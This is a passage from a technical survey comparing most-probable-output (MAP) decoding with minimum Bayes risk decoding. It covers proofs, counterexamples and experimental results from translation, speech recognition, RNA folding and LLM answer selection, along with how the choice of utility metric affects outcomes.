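The same inequality limits the damage from using MAP when its output has less than half the probability. MAP's expected loss can exceed a rival's by at most (1 − 2*p*(*m*)) times the distance between them. For A at 0.30, the limit is 0.40 and the actual excess over B is 0.27. A rival *c* has an expected loss of at least *p*(*m*) · *L*(*c*, *m*), because it incurs the loss *L*(*c*, *m*) whenever *m* is right, so MAP's expected loss is at most (1 − *p*(*m*))/*p*(*m*) times the lowest possible. This factor is 1 when *p*(*m*) is one half, 4 at one fifth and 99 at one hundredth, so the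 guarantee soon becomes useless as *p*(*m*) falls.

The triangle inequality is essential. Suppose an unknown number is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Under squared error, the best guess is the mean, 4, with an expected loss of 24, while the mode, 0, has an expected loss of 40. Squared error isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. The loss between 0 and 10 is 100, but the losses between 0 and 5 and between 5 and 10 add up to only 50. Under absolute error, which is a metric, the best guess is the median, which here is also the mode.

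If the loss is asymmetric, the result still holds, but with a higher threshold. Let σ be the largest ratio between the loss in one direction and the loss in the other. In the proof, the reduction in loss can now be up to σ times the increase, so *m* needs a probability of at least σ/(1 + σ). For example, if staying silent when a message was wanted is three times as bad as sending one when silence was wanted, silence needs a probability of at least 3/4. *Breakdown points of Fermat-Weber problems under gauge distances* (Comăneci and Plastria, 2023) shows that an adversary must corrupt a share of 1/(1 + σ) of a data set before the point with the smallest total distance to the data can end up arbitrarily far away, which leaves the same σ/(1 + σ) uncorrupted. Plastria had earlier claimed that the share was one half for asymmetric distances as well, until Comăneci pointed out the mistake.

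### An old result about where to build a warehouse

The one-half result is older than its use in speech recognition. In facility location, a planner looks for the site with the smallest total distance to a set of towns, weighting each town's distance by its demand. If one town has at least half the total demand, building there minimizes the weighted total. MBR under a metric loss is the same problem, with references as the towns, probability as demand and candidates as the possible sites.

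Comăneci and Plastria credit this majority theorem to the mathematician Christoph Witzgall. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Weber problem* lists his 1964 report on the subject for the US National Bureau of Standards. In *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions* (2005), Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues proved the result for speech recognition and used it to save computation. On a task with a low error rate, nearly two thirds of the test utterances met either the one-half condition or a wider one, so there was no need to run MBR on them.

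The wider condition covers metrics that take only whole-number values, such as the edit distance between two transcripts. Schlüter and colleagues restated it in 2010. Let *N* be the total probability of all transcripts exactly one edit away from *m*, and *n* the largest single probability among them. Then *m* is a best choice if

2*p*(*m*) + *N* − *n* ≥ 1.

The reason is that a reference one edit away from *m* favours a rival over *m* only when the rival is that reference. The loss of *m* against it is 1, and every other candidate also loses at least 1. The formula subtracts *n* to account for the one exception. Suppose the top transcript has a probability of 0.40 and four one-word variants have 0.07 each. The left side is 0.80 + 0.28 − 0.07 = 1.01, so the top transcript wins even if the remaining 0.32 belongs to transcripts that differ from it in every word.

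A narrower test is whether the top transcript's expected number of word errors is at most one half. If it is, the transcript's probability must be at least one half, because a transcript that isn't exactly right contains at least one error.

Schlüter and colleagues checked these conditions on three speech tasks, one with sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and two with speeches from the European Parliament. For each segment of speech, they listed the 10,000 most probable transcripts and used both MAP and MBR under edit distance to choose from that list. They also ran an approximation to MBR that works word by word and needs less computation. "All agree" in the table means all three methods gave the same transcript.

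| Task | Average words per segment | Top transcript has at least half | Any condition holds | All agree | Word error rate, MAP | Word error rate, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 16.4 | 76.6% | 81.9% | 95.8% | 3.95% | 3.78% |
| Parliament, Spanish | 37.2 | 28.9% | 34.4% | 79.4% | 9.63% | 9.49% |
| Parliament, English | 39.1 | 16.3% | 20.0% | 73.5% | 9.77% | 9.67% |

For the English speeches, the conditions guaranteed agreement on a fifth of the segments, but the methods agreed on nearly three quarters. MBR can improve results only on segments where the methods differ. In the *Wall Street Journal* data, they differed on 4.2% of segments, and MBR cut the word error rate on those from 16.6% to 13.2%. On the English speeches, they differed on about a quarter of the segments, but the error rate on those fell only from 12.9% to 12.6%.

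These figures probably make MAP look slightly better than it is. The experiment treated every transcript outside the list of 10,000 as impossible and rescaled the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, which raised the top transcript's probability.

Length explains much of the difference between the tasks. If each of *M* words is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the whole transcript is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*M*. This is below one half when *e* exceeds 1 − (1/2)^(1/*M*). The threshold is about 4% for 16.4 words, close to the error rate on the *Wall Street Journal* task, and about 1.8% for 39.1 words, far below the rate on the English speeches. For a 500-word answer, it is about 0.14%. The independence assumption is crude, but the calculation shows why the one-half condition is of little use for long outputs. Neural language models also often spread their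 probability over so many outputs that none has a probability near one half.

In *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012), the same group extended the analysis to whole-number metrics. Some of its conditions guarantee that the most probable output is also the MBR choice, and others only limit the loss from choosing it. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the number of outputs, whereas comparing every candidate with every reference takes time proportional to the square of that number. Simulations with edit distance supported the earlier finding that MBR improves results considerably mainly when the initial error rate is high.

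### How far apart the two rules can be

The most probable output can be a poor choice when its probability is below one half. Suppose the answer is a string of three binary digits, and a model gives 000 a probability of 0.25, each of 110, 101 and 011 a probability of 0.20, and 111 a probability of 0.15. The loss is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. MAP returns 000, which differs from 110, 101 and 011 in two positions and from 111 in three, so its expected loss is 2 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.65. The expected loss of 111 is 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.60 = 1.35, the lowest of any string.

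So the best choice is the least probable string with nonzero probability, and the mode has the highest expected loss of all eight three-bit strings. Even 100, 010 and 001, which have zero probability under the model, have a lower expected loss of 1.55 each.

Goldman and Witzgall (1970), in *A Localization Theorem for Optimal Facility Placement*, extended the majority theorem from a single town to a region. A region with at least half the demand must contain a best site if it also satisfies a further condition. The example also shows that some such condition is needed, because the strings 110, 101 and 011 together have a probability of 0.60, but the best choice, 111, isn't among them.

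In practice, the two rules rarely disagree so sharply. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System* reports that the first work on MBR with edit distance found the chosen transcript was generally among the ten most probable. The same paper gives a constructed example in which the MBR choice has zero probability under the model, like the fifth tree in Goodman's toy grammar.

### Deciding one position at a time

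Hamming distance adds up the errors at each position, so the expected loss of a string is the sum of the probabilities that each digit is wrong. We can therefore choose each digit separately, using only its marginal probability, which is its probability at that position regardless of the rest of the string. In the example, the probability of a 1 is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55 at every position. Choosing 1 adds 0.45 to the expected loss and choosing 0 adds 0.55, so the best string is 111.

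The general rule is to put a 1 wherever the marginal probability of a 1 exceeds one half. This works for strings of any length and any dependence between positions, as long as every combination of digits is a candidate. With three digits, all eight strings are easy to enumerate, but with 100 digits there are about 10^30 strings and still only 100 marginal probabilities.

Carvalho and Lawrence introduced this idea to computational biology as the *centroid estimator*, the choice with the lowest expected Hamming loss. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* (Hamada, Kiryu and colleagues, 2011) applies it to problems such as predicting how an RNA molecule folds. When RNA folds, some of its bases pair up, so a binary string can describe the fold, with one digit for each possible pair of bases and a 1 if the two are joined. There are so many possible folds that even the most probable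 one is very unlikely to be exactly right, which makes it a poor basis for a prediction.

Not every binary string is a possible fold, since a base can have only one partner. Thresholding at one half satisfies this constraint. If the probability that base 5 pairs with base 20 is more than one half, the probability that it pairs with base 30 must be less than one half, because no fold contains both pairs. Hamada and colleagues prove a general version for constraints of this kind.

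They also adjust the balance between the two types of error. Their *γ-centroid estimator* gives a score of γ for each correctly predicted 1 and a score of 1 for each correctly predicted 0. If a digit is 1 with probability *q*, predicting 1 has an expected score of γ*q* and predicting 0 has 1 − *q*, so 1 is the better prediction when *q* is above a threshold of 1/(γ + 1). The ordinary centroid has γ = 1. Raising γ to 3 lowers the threshold to one quarter, which suits someone who would rather predict a few false pairs than miss real ones. In the three-digit example, lowering γ to 0.5 raises the threshold to two thirds, and the best choice goes back to 000.

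Below a threshold of one half, two incompatible pairs can both qualify. For RNA folds and alignments of two sequences, Hamada and colleagues find the best compatible set by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from shorter stretches of the sequences. There appears to be no efficient method for evolutionary trees.

A related calculation can locate binding sites, the short stretches of DNA where certain proteins attach. Carvalho (2013), in *Bayesian Centroid Estimation for Motif Discovery*, scores a predicted site by how much it overlaps the true one, so probability at nearby positions adds to its expected score. Suppose a site is six letters long and starts at position 10 with probability 0.30, or at positions 40, 41 and 42 with probabilities 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20. MAP chooses position 10, which has an expected overlap of at most about 2 letters even if the remaining 0.05 is close by.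 Position 41 has an expected overlap of at least 6 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.5 letters. When the probabilities have a clear peak, both methods pick the same site, as in Carvalho's first worked example.

Ordinary text is harder, because the words of two sentences don't line up by position. The word-by-word approximation in the speech experiments therefore aligns every transcript to one starting transcript, inserting empty words where needed. Schlüter and colleagues then take the most probable word, or no word, at each position. The result becomes the new starting transcript, and they repeat this until the transcript stops changing. The number of mismatches in this alignment is never less than the true edit distance, and for the starting transcript the two are equal. Each round therefore never raises the expected edit distance, though the process may not find the best possible transcript.

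Choosing the parts of an output separately can produce a bad combination. Suppose three treatment plans are equally likely to be right, and each contains a different two of the same three drugs. Each drug has a marginal probability of two thirds, so thresholding selects all three. This minimizes expected Hamming loss, because the combination differs from each plan by only one drug, for an expected loss of 1, while each plan has an expected loss of 4/3. If the three drugs are dangerous together, Hamming loss is the wrong loss to use. Hamada and colleagues warn of such "chimeric" results. Limiting the candidates to outputs to which the model gives nonzero probability would rule out this combination, but it would also rule out harmless ones like Goodman's fifth tree.

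### Continuous quantities

For texts and binary strings, the MAP output is exactly the one that minimizes expected 0-1 loss. This doesn't hold when the answer is a continuous quantity, such as a length or a temperature, because any exact value has probability zero. Every candidate then has an expected 0-1 loss of 1, so minimizing it can't distinguish between them.

The usual remedy is to count a candidate as correct if it lies within a small distance of the right answer. The best candidate is then the centre of the window that contains the most probability. As the window shrinks, its probability divided by its width approaches the probability density at its centre. However, *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2018) shows that the best candidate does not always approach the peak of the density. MAP is therefore not always a limit of rules that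 minimise expected loss, though several textbooks conclude from the shrinking window that it is.

Their counterexample is a density with a sharp peak of height 1 at zero. It also has a plateau of height 1 − 1/2^*n* and width about 1/2^*n* at each positive whole number *n*. The plateaus get narrower and taller as *n* grows, but none reaches height 1, so the only mode is zero.

With a window of width 1/16, the average density around the peak is about 0.83, because the peak falls away so steeply. The plateau at 4 is almost as wide as the window and has a height of about 0.94, so it is a better choice. If we shrink the window to 1/256, the average around the peak rises to about 0.96, but the plateau at 8 now fits the window and has a height of 0.996. However small the window gets, some plateau further out has a higher average density than the peak. As the window shrinks, the best choice therefore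 moves towards infinity, while the MAP estimate stays at zero.

The textbook argument fails because the averages converge at different speeds in different places. As the window shrinks, the average density in a window around any fixed point approaches the density at that point. But the maximum can be at a new point for each window size, where the average is already close to its limit while the average at the peak is still well below its own. Convergence at every point separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the maximisers converge.

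Bassett and Deride correct the claim by adding a condition: for some height, the set of points where the density is at least that high must be bounded and contain a small interval (or, in several dimensions, a small ball). The counterexample fails this condition at every height. Below height 1, the set includes infinitely many plateaus and is unbounded, and at height 1 it contains only zero. When the condition holds, the best candidates stay within a bounded region as the windows shrink, and any value they approach is a mode. A density with a strict single peak, which never dips and rises again, always satisfies the condition, as the normal distribution does.

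Even without the condition, MAP comes close to the best choice in one respect. In the counterexample, the average densities at the peak and at the best plateau both approach 1, so the disadvantage of choosing zero becomes negligible relative to the width of the window. Bassett and Deride prove that any mode of a density with a finite maximum is a limit of choices that are approximately best in this sense. Such choices can be nearly as good as the best ones but lie far from them.

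The peak also depends on the scale of measurement, so choosing a scale for MAP means choosing a loss. Suppose the logarithm of a waiting time in minutes has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of the logarithm peaks at 0, which corresponds to one minute, but the density of the time itself peaks at about 22 seconds. If an estimate counts as correct when it is within some tolerance of the truth, then as the tolerance shrinks, the best estimate approaches one minute for a tolerance set as a percentage and about 22 seconds for one set in seconds.

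## What experiments show when probability is spread over many outputs

When every output has less than half the probability, MAP and MBR can choose different outputs. MBR's choice is at least as good as MAP's according to the model's probabilities, but those probabilities may be wrong, so researchers compare both choices with human-written references.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how widely translation models spread their probability. They trained models to translate between English and German, using 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and two languages with little translated text, Nepali and Sinhala. For each input, they sampled 1,000 translations from the model and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On sentences held back from the training data, the total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the language pair.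 On separate test sets, it averaged 6.9% to 9.1% for German and 0.2% to 0.9% for Nepali and Sinhala, whose test sentences came from a different kind of text than the training data.

For 41.5% to 87.3% of the test inputs, depending on the language pair, all 1,000 sampled translations were different. A translation with a probability of one half would have appeared about 500 times, and one with a probability of 1% about ten times, so these inputs are far from meeting the one-half condition.

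### Why the most probable translation can be empty

Translation systems usually look for the most probable output with beam search. With a beam of size ten, the system keeps ten partial translations. At each step it extends each one by every possible token and keeps the ten most probable results, stopping when the best of the ten is complete. The most probable translation can drop out early if its opening is improbable, so beam search only approximates MAP. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, calls missing the mode a search error and distinguishes it from a model error, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one.

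Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, eliminated search errors by discarding every partial translation that was already less probable than some complete one. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so no extension of a discarded translation could be the mode. They found the exact mode for all 2,169 English sentences they translated into German.

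Beam search with a beam of ten missed the mode, the model's most probable translation, for 57.7% of the sentences. Its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The exact modes scored 2.1, so beam search had worked well partly because it often missed the mode. The mode was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for 25.8% with a stronger model.

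The empty translation has an advantage because its probability is a single factor, the chance of stopping at once, whereas the probability of a 20-token translation is the product of 21 factors, including the chance of stopping at the end. If each of those 21 factors is 0.8, the 20-token translation has a probability of about 0.9%, so the empty translation is more probable if the chance of stopping at once is 1%.

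The meeting example has the same structure, and a larger version shows why averaging discards such an output. Suppose silence has a probability of 0.001, and 2,000 wordings of the Tuesday message share the rest equally. Each wording then has a probability of about 0.0005, so MAP chooses silence. If any two wordings have a utility of at least 0.5 for each other, each wording has an expected utility of about 0.5 or more. Silence has an expected utility of only 0.001, because its utility is zero against every reference except itself.

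### The first comparison with sampled translations

Eikema and Aziz then tested MBR with 30 random samples per sentence. The samples served both as candidates and as *pseudo-references*, stand-ins for the unknown reference. The utility was METEOR, a word-matching score out of 100. They also used METEOR for the final evaluation, which somewhat favors MBR in the comparison. In the table of test-set results, "best of 30" is the score from using the human reference to pick the best sample, which no real system can do.

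| Direction | Beam search | Average single sample | MBR | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 34.9 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 39.4 | 26.6 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 31.3 | 30.6 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali to English | 17.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 18.4 | 13.7 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

On average, MBR scored higher than beam search for the low-resource pairs (26.0 against 24.3) but lower between English and German (34.4 against 37.1). The whole low-resource gain came from translating out of English, and MBR was slightly worse when translating into English.

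The quality of the samples explains more of this pattern than the spread of probability, which was wide in all six cases. MBR clearly beat beam search where an average sample was about as good as the beam search output, and lost by the most where an average sample was 13 or 14 points worse. MBR had almost no room to win for English to German, because even a perfect choice among the 30 samples would have gained less than a point over beam search.

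MBR's advantage on the low-resource pairs also depended on how the models were trained. With label smoothing, a common training technique that shifts a little probability from the correct token to all the others, beam search averaged 25.9 on these pairs, almost the same as MBR's 26.0 without it.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, independently tested MBR with up to 100 samples. On text like the training data, MBR approached beam search as the number of samples increased but didn't overtake it. They also trained a German-English system on medical text and tested it on four unfamiliar kinds of text, where MBR beat beam search on two of them. One likely reason is that MBR returned fewer hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source.

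### Was the model or the rule to blame?

Stahlberg and Byrne attributed the empty translations to the model. They argued that a model that ranks an empty translation above every real one doesn't properly account for the content of the source sentence. Eikema and Aziz instead attributed the problem to the rule of choosing the most probable output. Random samples from their models matched the lengths of human translations reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually too short. The empty translation was also rare among the samples. When it appeared at all in a set of 1,000, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

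Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfect model can have a useless mode. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has a probability of ε/10, so the mode is good as long as ε is below one third. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are 2^100 good abstracts, the mode is good only if ε is below about 8 × 10^−30. With one bad example in a trillion, a model that had learned the distribution exactly would almost never sample a bad abstract, but its most probable abstract would be bad.

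The mode does better under other kinds of noise. If each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake, a random story has ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has none, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. MBR over a few dozen random samples would almost certainly return a story with mistakes.

Results from exact search on larger models fit this account. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the prompts they gave to LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. Most of the exceptions were prompts for a fact with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on complete replies, the most probable output was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts. In a translation model, the probability of the empty output fell as the source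 sentence got longer, but more slowly than the number of possible translations grew.

*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) supports a similar conclusion by comparing two tasks on the same type of network. Correcting a sentence's grammar leaves less freedom than translating it. The grammar model gave its most probable output 40% of the probability on average, and beam search always found that output once the beam was wider than ten. Widening the beam further did not make the corrections worse. The translation models rarely put even half the probability on their 1,000 most probable outputs combined, and wide beams made the translations worse.

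An output with 40% of the probability is close to meeting the one-half condition. Under a metric loss, its expected loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest possible, which limits how much MBR could improve on it.

Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Human translators hardly ever return an empty translation, so a model that does so once in a thousand times is flawed. Under random sampling the flaw affects one translation in a thousand, but under exact MAP it can affect every translation of a given sentence. In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) considers all the existing explanations incomplete and argues that good modes are possible but that there is no reason to expect them. In the lecture slides *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, Aziz and Eikema (2025) describe the model as making predictions "about what is possible,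 not about what ought to be", which leaves the choice of output to a decision rule.

MAP can work better if bad outputs are excluded first. Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the human one. On the roughly half of the sentences for which this search was fast enough, it scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. Yoshida and colleagues likewise found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent, if the length allowed a full sentence. But this approach requires knowing what to exclude. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, for example, which a length limit wouldn't prevent.

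MBR needs no such list if the bad outputs are unlike the rest. Müller and Sennrich tested this by replacing some translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% were copies, beam search returned copies around half the time and MBR less than 10% of the time, using the same model. This protection is limited because the copy is a single string for any one input, so it can meet the one-half condition like any other output.

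### Speech recognition with current models

Transcribing speech allows much less freedom of wording than translation, and most speech systems still use beam search. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2026) compared beam search with MBR over 64 samples, mainly using OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. The utility was BLEU and the main evaluation metric was word error rate, so MBR wasn't optimising the metric used to evaluate it. The beam search column in the table gives the best result from beam sizes of 1, 5 and 20.

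| Model and recordings | Beam search | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, audiobooks | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Whisper large, audiobooks | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| S2T, audiobooks | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| SeamlessM4T, audiobooks | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Whisper large, audiobooks with loud noise | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Whisper large, parliamentary speeches with loud noise | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| Whisper large, meetings with loud noise | 38.0% | 56.8% |

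Jinnai describes Whisper's distributions as sharply peaked, so the gains with Whisper are larger than the one-half condition might suggest. But a model can be confident about each token without being confident about the whole transcript. The condition also applies to each recording separately, so MBR can lower the average error rate by improving the transcripts of a minority of uncertain recordings.

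Some of MBR's gain may come from its candidates rather than its selection rule, since it chose among random samples that beam search never evaluated. With Whisper small, widening the beam from 1 to 20 raised the error rate from 6.7% to 8.5%, which suggests that beam search was finding probable but bad transcripts, as it does in translation.

MBR didn't always help more when the model was more uncertain. With noise as loud as the speech, it removed about 30% of the errors. With noise 20 decibels louder than the speech, it removed only about 10%, perhaps because the samples shared too few correct words for their agreement to be informative.

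MBR clearly lost to beam search only on the meetings. Many utterances there are a word or two long, such as "yeah" or "hmm", and MBR did much worse on utterances of fewer than six words. Jinnai attributes this to BLEU, which finds no overlap between, say, "yeah" and "yes". The candidates then tie at zero, so MBR has no basis for choosing among them.

MBR also had no useful alternatives to choose from with Wav2Vec 2.0, a different type of speech recogniser. The model's distribution was so concentrated that random sampling kept producing the MAP transcript, unless Jinnai raised the randomness so far that the transcripts became poor. In speech translation between Japanese and English, by contrast, MBR beat beam search in both directions on every measure.

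### Choosing from the same set of outputs

A cleaner comparison gives both rules the same candidates. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for a task in which a language model marks the mistakes in a translation and labels each as major or minor. Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, produced up to 256 annotations of each translation. MAP chose the most probable of these, majority voting chose the most frequent, and MBR chose the one with the highest average similarity to the rest.

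In one reported example, MAP's choice had a log-likelihood of −2.86, or a probability of about 6%. The correct human annotation had a probability of about 0.002%. The most probable annotation was wrong, and its probability was far below one half.

With 256 annotations, MBR scored between 0.932 and 0.938 on SoftF1, the similarity measure it was maximising, while MAP scored between 0.905 and 0.926. The results were closer on other measures. On an older overlap score, MBR scored lower than MAP with Llama (0.513 against 0.531) and higher with the other three models. When the task was to rank whole translation systems, MBR did better than MAP with all four models, but by only 0.002 with one of them. Sixteen annotations were too few for a consistent gain over MAP.

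The number of errors marked is a useful check because the utility didn't target it directly. Human annotators marked about 9,000 major errors and 15,500 minor ones. Llama marked 18,900 major and 18,700 minor errors with MAP, and 13,100 major and 20,100 minor errors with MBR. MBR was therefore much closer to the human count for major errors and slightly further from it for minor ones.

Lyu and colleagues also trained Llama to prefer the annotations that MBR ranked highest over those it ranked lowest. The new model scored 0.938 on SoftF1 by taking the most probable token at each step, compared with 0.932 for the original model with MBR. Training a model for the right utility can therefore make its most probable outputs good ones.

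### How concentrated current models are

Training a model to follow instructions concentrates its probability on fewer outputs, and the effect can be extreme for short answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculates the exact probabilities that models give to each number when asked to pick one from a range of 30. One model's most probable number was 17 before this training, with a probability of 0.178, and 15 afterwards, with a probability of 0.993. When one output is that probable, MAP and MBR choose it under any metric loss, but this doesn't mean it is a good answer.

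Longer texts are different. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the *branching factor*, the effective number of choices a model has per token. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that always chooses evenly between two tokens has a branching factor of 2. Training models to be helpful and safe typically reduced it by a factor of two to five. Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a branching factor of about 1.23 on science and mathematics questions, at settings that reduce randomness.

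Because choices multiply from token to token, even 1.23 choices per token gives a 20-token text about 63 effective versions and a 100-token text about a billion. A model can therefore put most of its probability on one token at every step and still spread its probability over many whole texts. These figures don't determine the probability of the most likely text, which can be well above the average.

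For a reasoning model, though, users mostly care about the final answer, and self-consistency adds up the probabilities of all the chains that reach it. An answer can easily have a probability above one half even when every chain has a probability below one in a million. Majority voting over enough samples will then almost certainly return that answer, and further votes change little. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that extra votes barely improve accuracy once the branching factor is low.

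## Choosing the loss, and what happens when it is a poor proxy

Bertsch and colleagues describe every MBR method by four choices: the candidates, the references, the probabilities of the references, and the utility. The utility expresses the designer's idea of a good output, and small changes to it can change the result. In the meeting example, three ways of counting shared words give three different replies.

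### Exact matches and votes

Self-consistency uses the simplest utility, which depends only on whether two outputs reach the same final answer. An output's expected utility is then the probability of its answer, which the vote estimates from samples. If we treat the day as the answer in the meeting example, B, C and D each have an expected utility of 0.70, and A has 0.30. The three-way tie is harmless, because choosing this utility means deciding that wording doesn't matter.

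Exact match suits a maths problem, where a nearly correct answer is still wrong. The main risk is an error in the matching, such as treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. For code, Bertsch and colleagues list a method that runs the sampled programs and compares their results, so two programs can match even if they share no lines.

Voting works less well when near misses have value, because it can pick an isolated answer over a cluster of similar ones, as MAP did when locating a binding site. Graded scores solve this problem. In range voting, each voter scores every candidate, and the highest total wins. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR with the references as equally weighted voters.

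### Counting shared words

The older utilities for free text count words, or short sequences of words, that the candidate shares with the reference. *Precision* is the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are. The table shows these scores for the meeting example, where each score is 1 if both messages are empty.

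| Reply | Words | Expected precision | Expected recall | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (empty) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| B "The meeting is on Tuesday" | 5 | 0.530 | 0.550 | **0.532** |
| C "The meeting will be on Tuesday" | 6 | 0.483 | **0.583** | 0.521 |
| D "It's on Tuesday" | 3 | **0.533** | 0.383 | 0.436 |

Scoring by precision selects the shortest message because it has few words that could fail to match the reference, while scoring by recall selects the longest because it covers more of whatever the reference contains.

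Müller and Sennrich found the same effect in real translations. They used several versions of chrF, a metric that compares short sequences of characters and can weight either precision or recall more heavily. Human translations from German into French averaged 20.2 tokens, and random samples from the model averaged 20.0. MBR translations averaged 18.0 tokens with a precision-weighted chrF and 20.9 with a recall-weighted one. The samples had about the right length, so the bias came from the utility. Scoring each pair of translations in both directions and taking the harmonic mean didn't remove the bias, since the results were shorter than the human translations in all four language pairs.

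The translations also overused common words, though less than beam search did. Müller and Sennrich attribute this to surface matching, because a rare word in one sample seldom occurs in the others and so adds little to that sample's score.

Swapping the candidate and the reference turns precision into recall and recall into precision. BLEU and COMET, a more recent metric, also depend on the direction of comparison. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) tested whether the reverse comparison adds anything useful. They split the utility into two factors. The first is the candidate's share of the total utility that all candidates get against a given reference, and the second is that reference's share of the total across all references. The product of the two is the ordinary utility, up to a constant. They then included the same two factors with the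 roles reversed, and gave each of the four an adjustable weight.

On 12 translation tests, putting more weight on the reversed comparison steadily lowered results with BLEU and chrF, and lowered results with COMET once the weight passed 0.25. One likely reason is that each candidate's reversed shares are scaled to add up to 1, so they reflect which references it resembles most, not how good it is overall. Results improved only with BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, up to a weight of about 1.25 to 1.5. BERTScore gives the same score in both directions, so its gain must come from the reweighting, not the reversal.

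Weights tuned on the 2022 English-German test raised chrF on the 2023 test only slightly, from 50.05 to 50.18. Without better evidence for reversing a metric, a designer may as well use it in the direction its developers intended.

### Learned metrics and language-model judges

Word overlap can also score a wrong reply above correct ones. If B is the reference, "The meeting is on Thursday" has an F1 of 0.80, while the correct replies C and D have 0.73 and 0.50.

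Newer metrics try to compare meanings. BERTScore represents each word by a vector that a language model computes from its context, and matches words whose vectors are similar. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. They can score an unusual but correct wording highly. But a metric that ranks translations well may still get the sizes of the differences wrong, which matters because minimum Bayes risk averages the scores.

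Bertsch and colleagues compared three utilities on summaries of news articles. MBR scored 46.9 on the word-overlap measure ROUGE-1 when it used ROUGE-1 as the utility, 46.3 with the translation metric BEER and 46.0 with BERTScore. The best method without MBR scored 44.0, so the choice of utility mattered less than whether MBR was used. But in an earlier test with the same data and model, MBR with BEER had done worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think this was because the candidates were different.

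Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used a language model as the utility. Their main judge, Prometheus 2 7B, scores a candidate from 1 to 5, given the request, a scoring guide and a reference. For each request, they sampled 30 answers from one of five Llama models and used the answers as references for one another. They evaluated the chosen answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and the result is corrected for length. The table shows the average change in win rate compared with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

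| Method | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MBR with the judge | +3.62 |
| Same judge without references | +1.74 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.33 |
| Beam search | −0.50 |
| MBR with whole-text embeddings | −1.42 |
| Longest answer | −3.51 |

The embeddings represent each answer as a single vector, and the utility is the similarity between two vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is too coarse to distinguish between 30 answers that all say roughly the same thing. A metric that distinguishes unrelated texts well can still be useless for choosing among one model's answers to the same question.

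The judge helped even a model ten times its size, raising the win rate of Llama 3 70B from 42.7% to 46.0%. Gains were larger for writing than for mathematics and coding.

### Scoring a candidate without a reference

Using the judge without references is an example of *best-of-n*, in which a scorer gives each of *n* candidates a score *v*(*c*) and the system returns the highest. This is still expected-utility maximisation, with a utility that is the same whatever the right answer is:

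Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *v*(*c*) = *v*(*c*), summing over all references *r*.

The probabilities add up to 1 and drop out of the expected loss. The model's distribution still affects which candidates are available, but not which one is chosen.

Suppose "The meeting is on Thursday" is one of the candidates. A scorer that has the request and the reply but no calendar has no basis for ranking it below B. MBR has one, because it compares the candidate with the other samples, most of which say Tuesday. But if the scorer has information that the model lacks, best-of-*n* can correct a mistake that most of the samples share. A scorer trained to predict human ratings in effect estimates an expected utility, with the averaging done in training.

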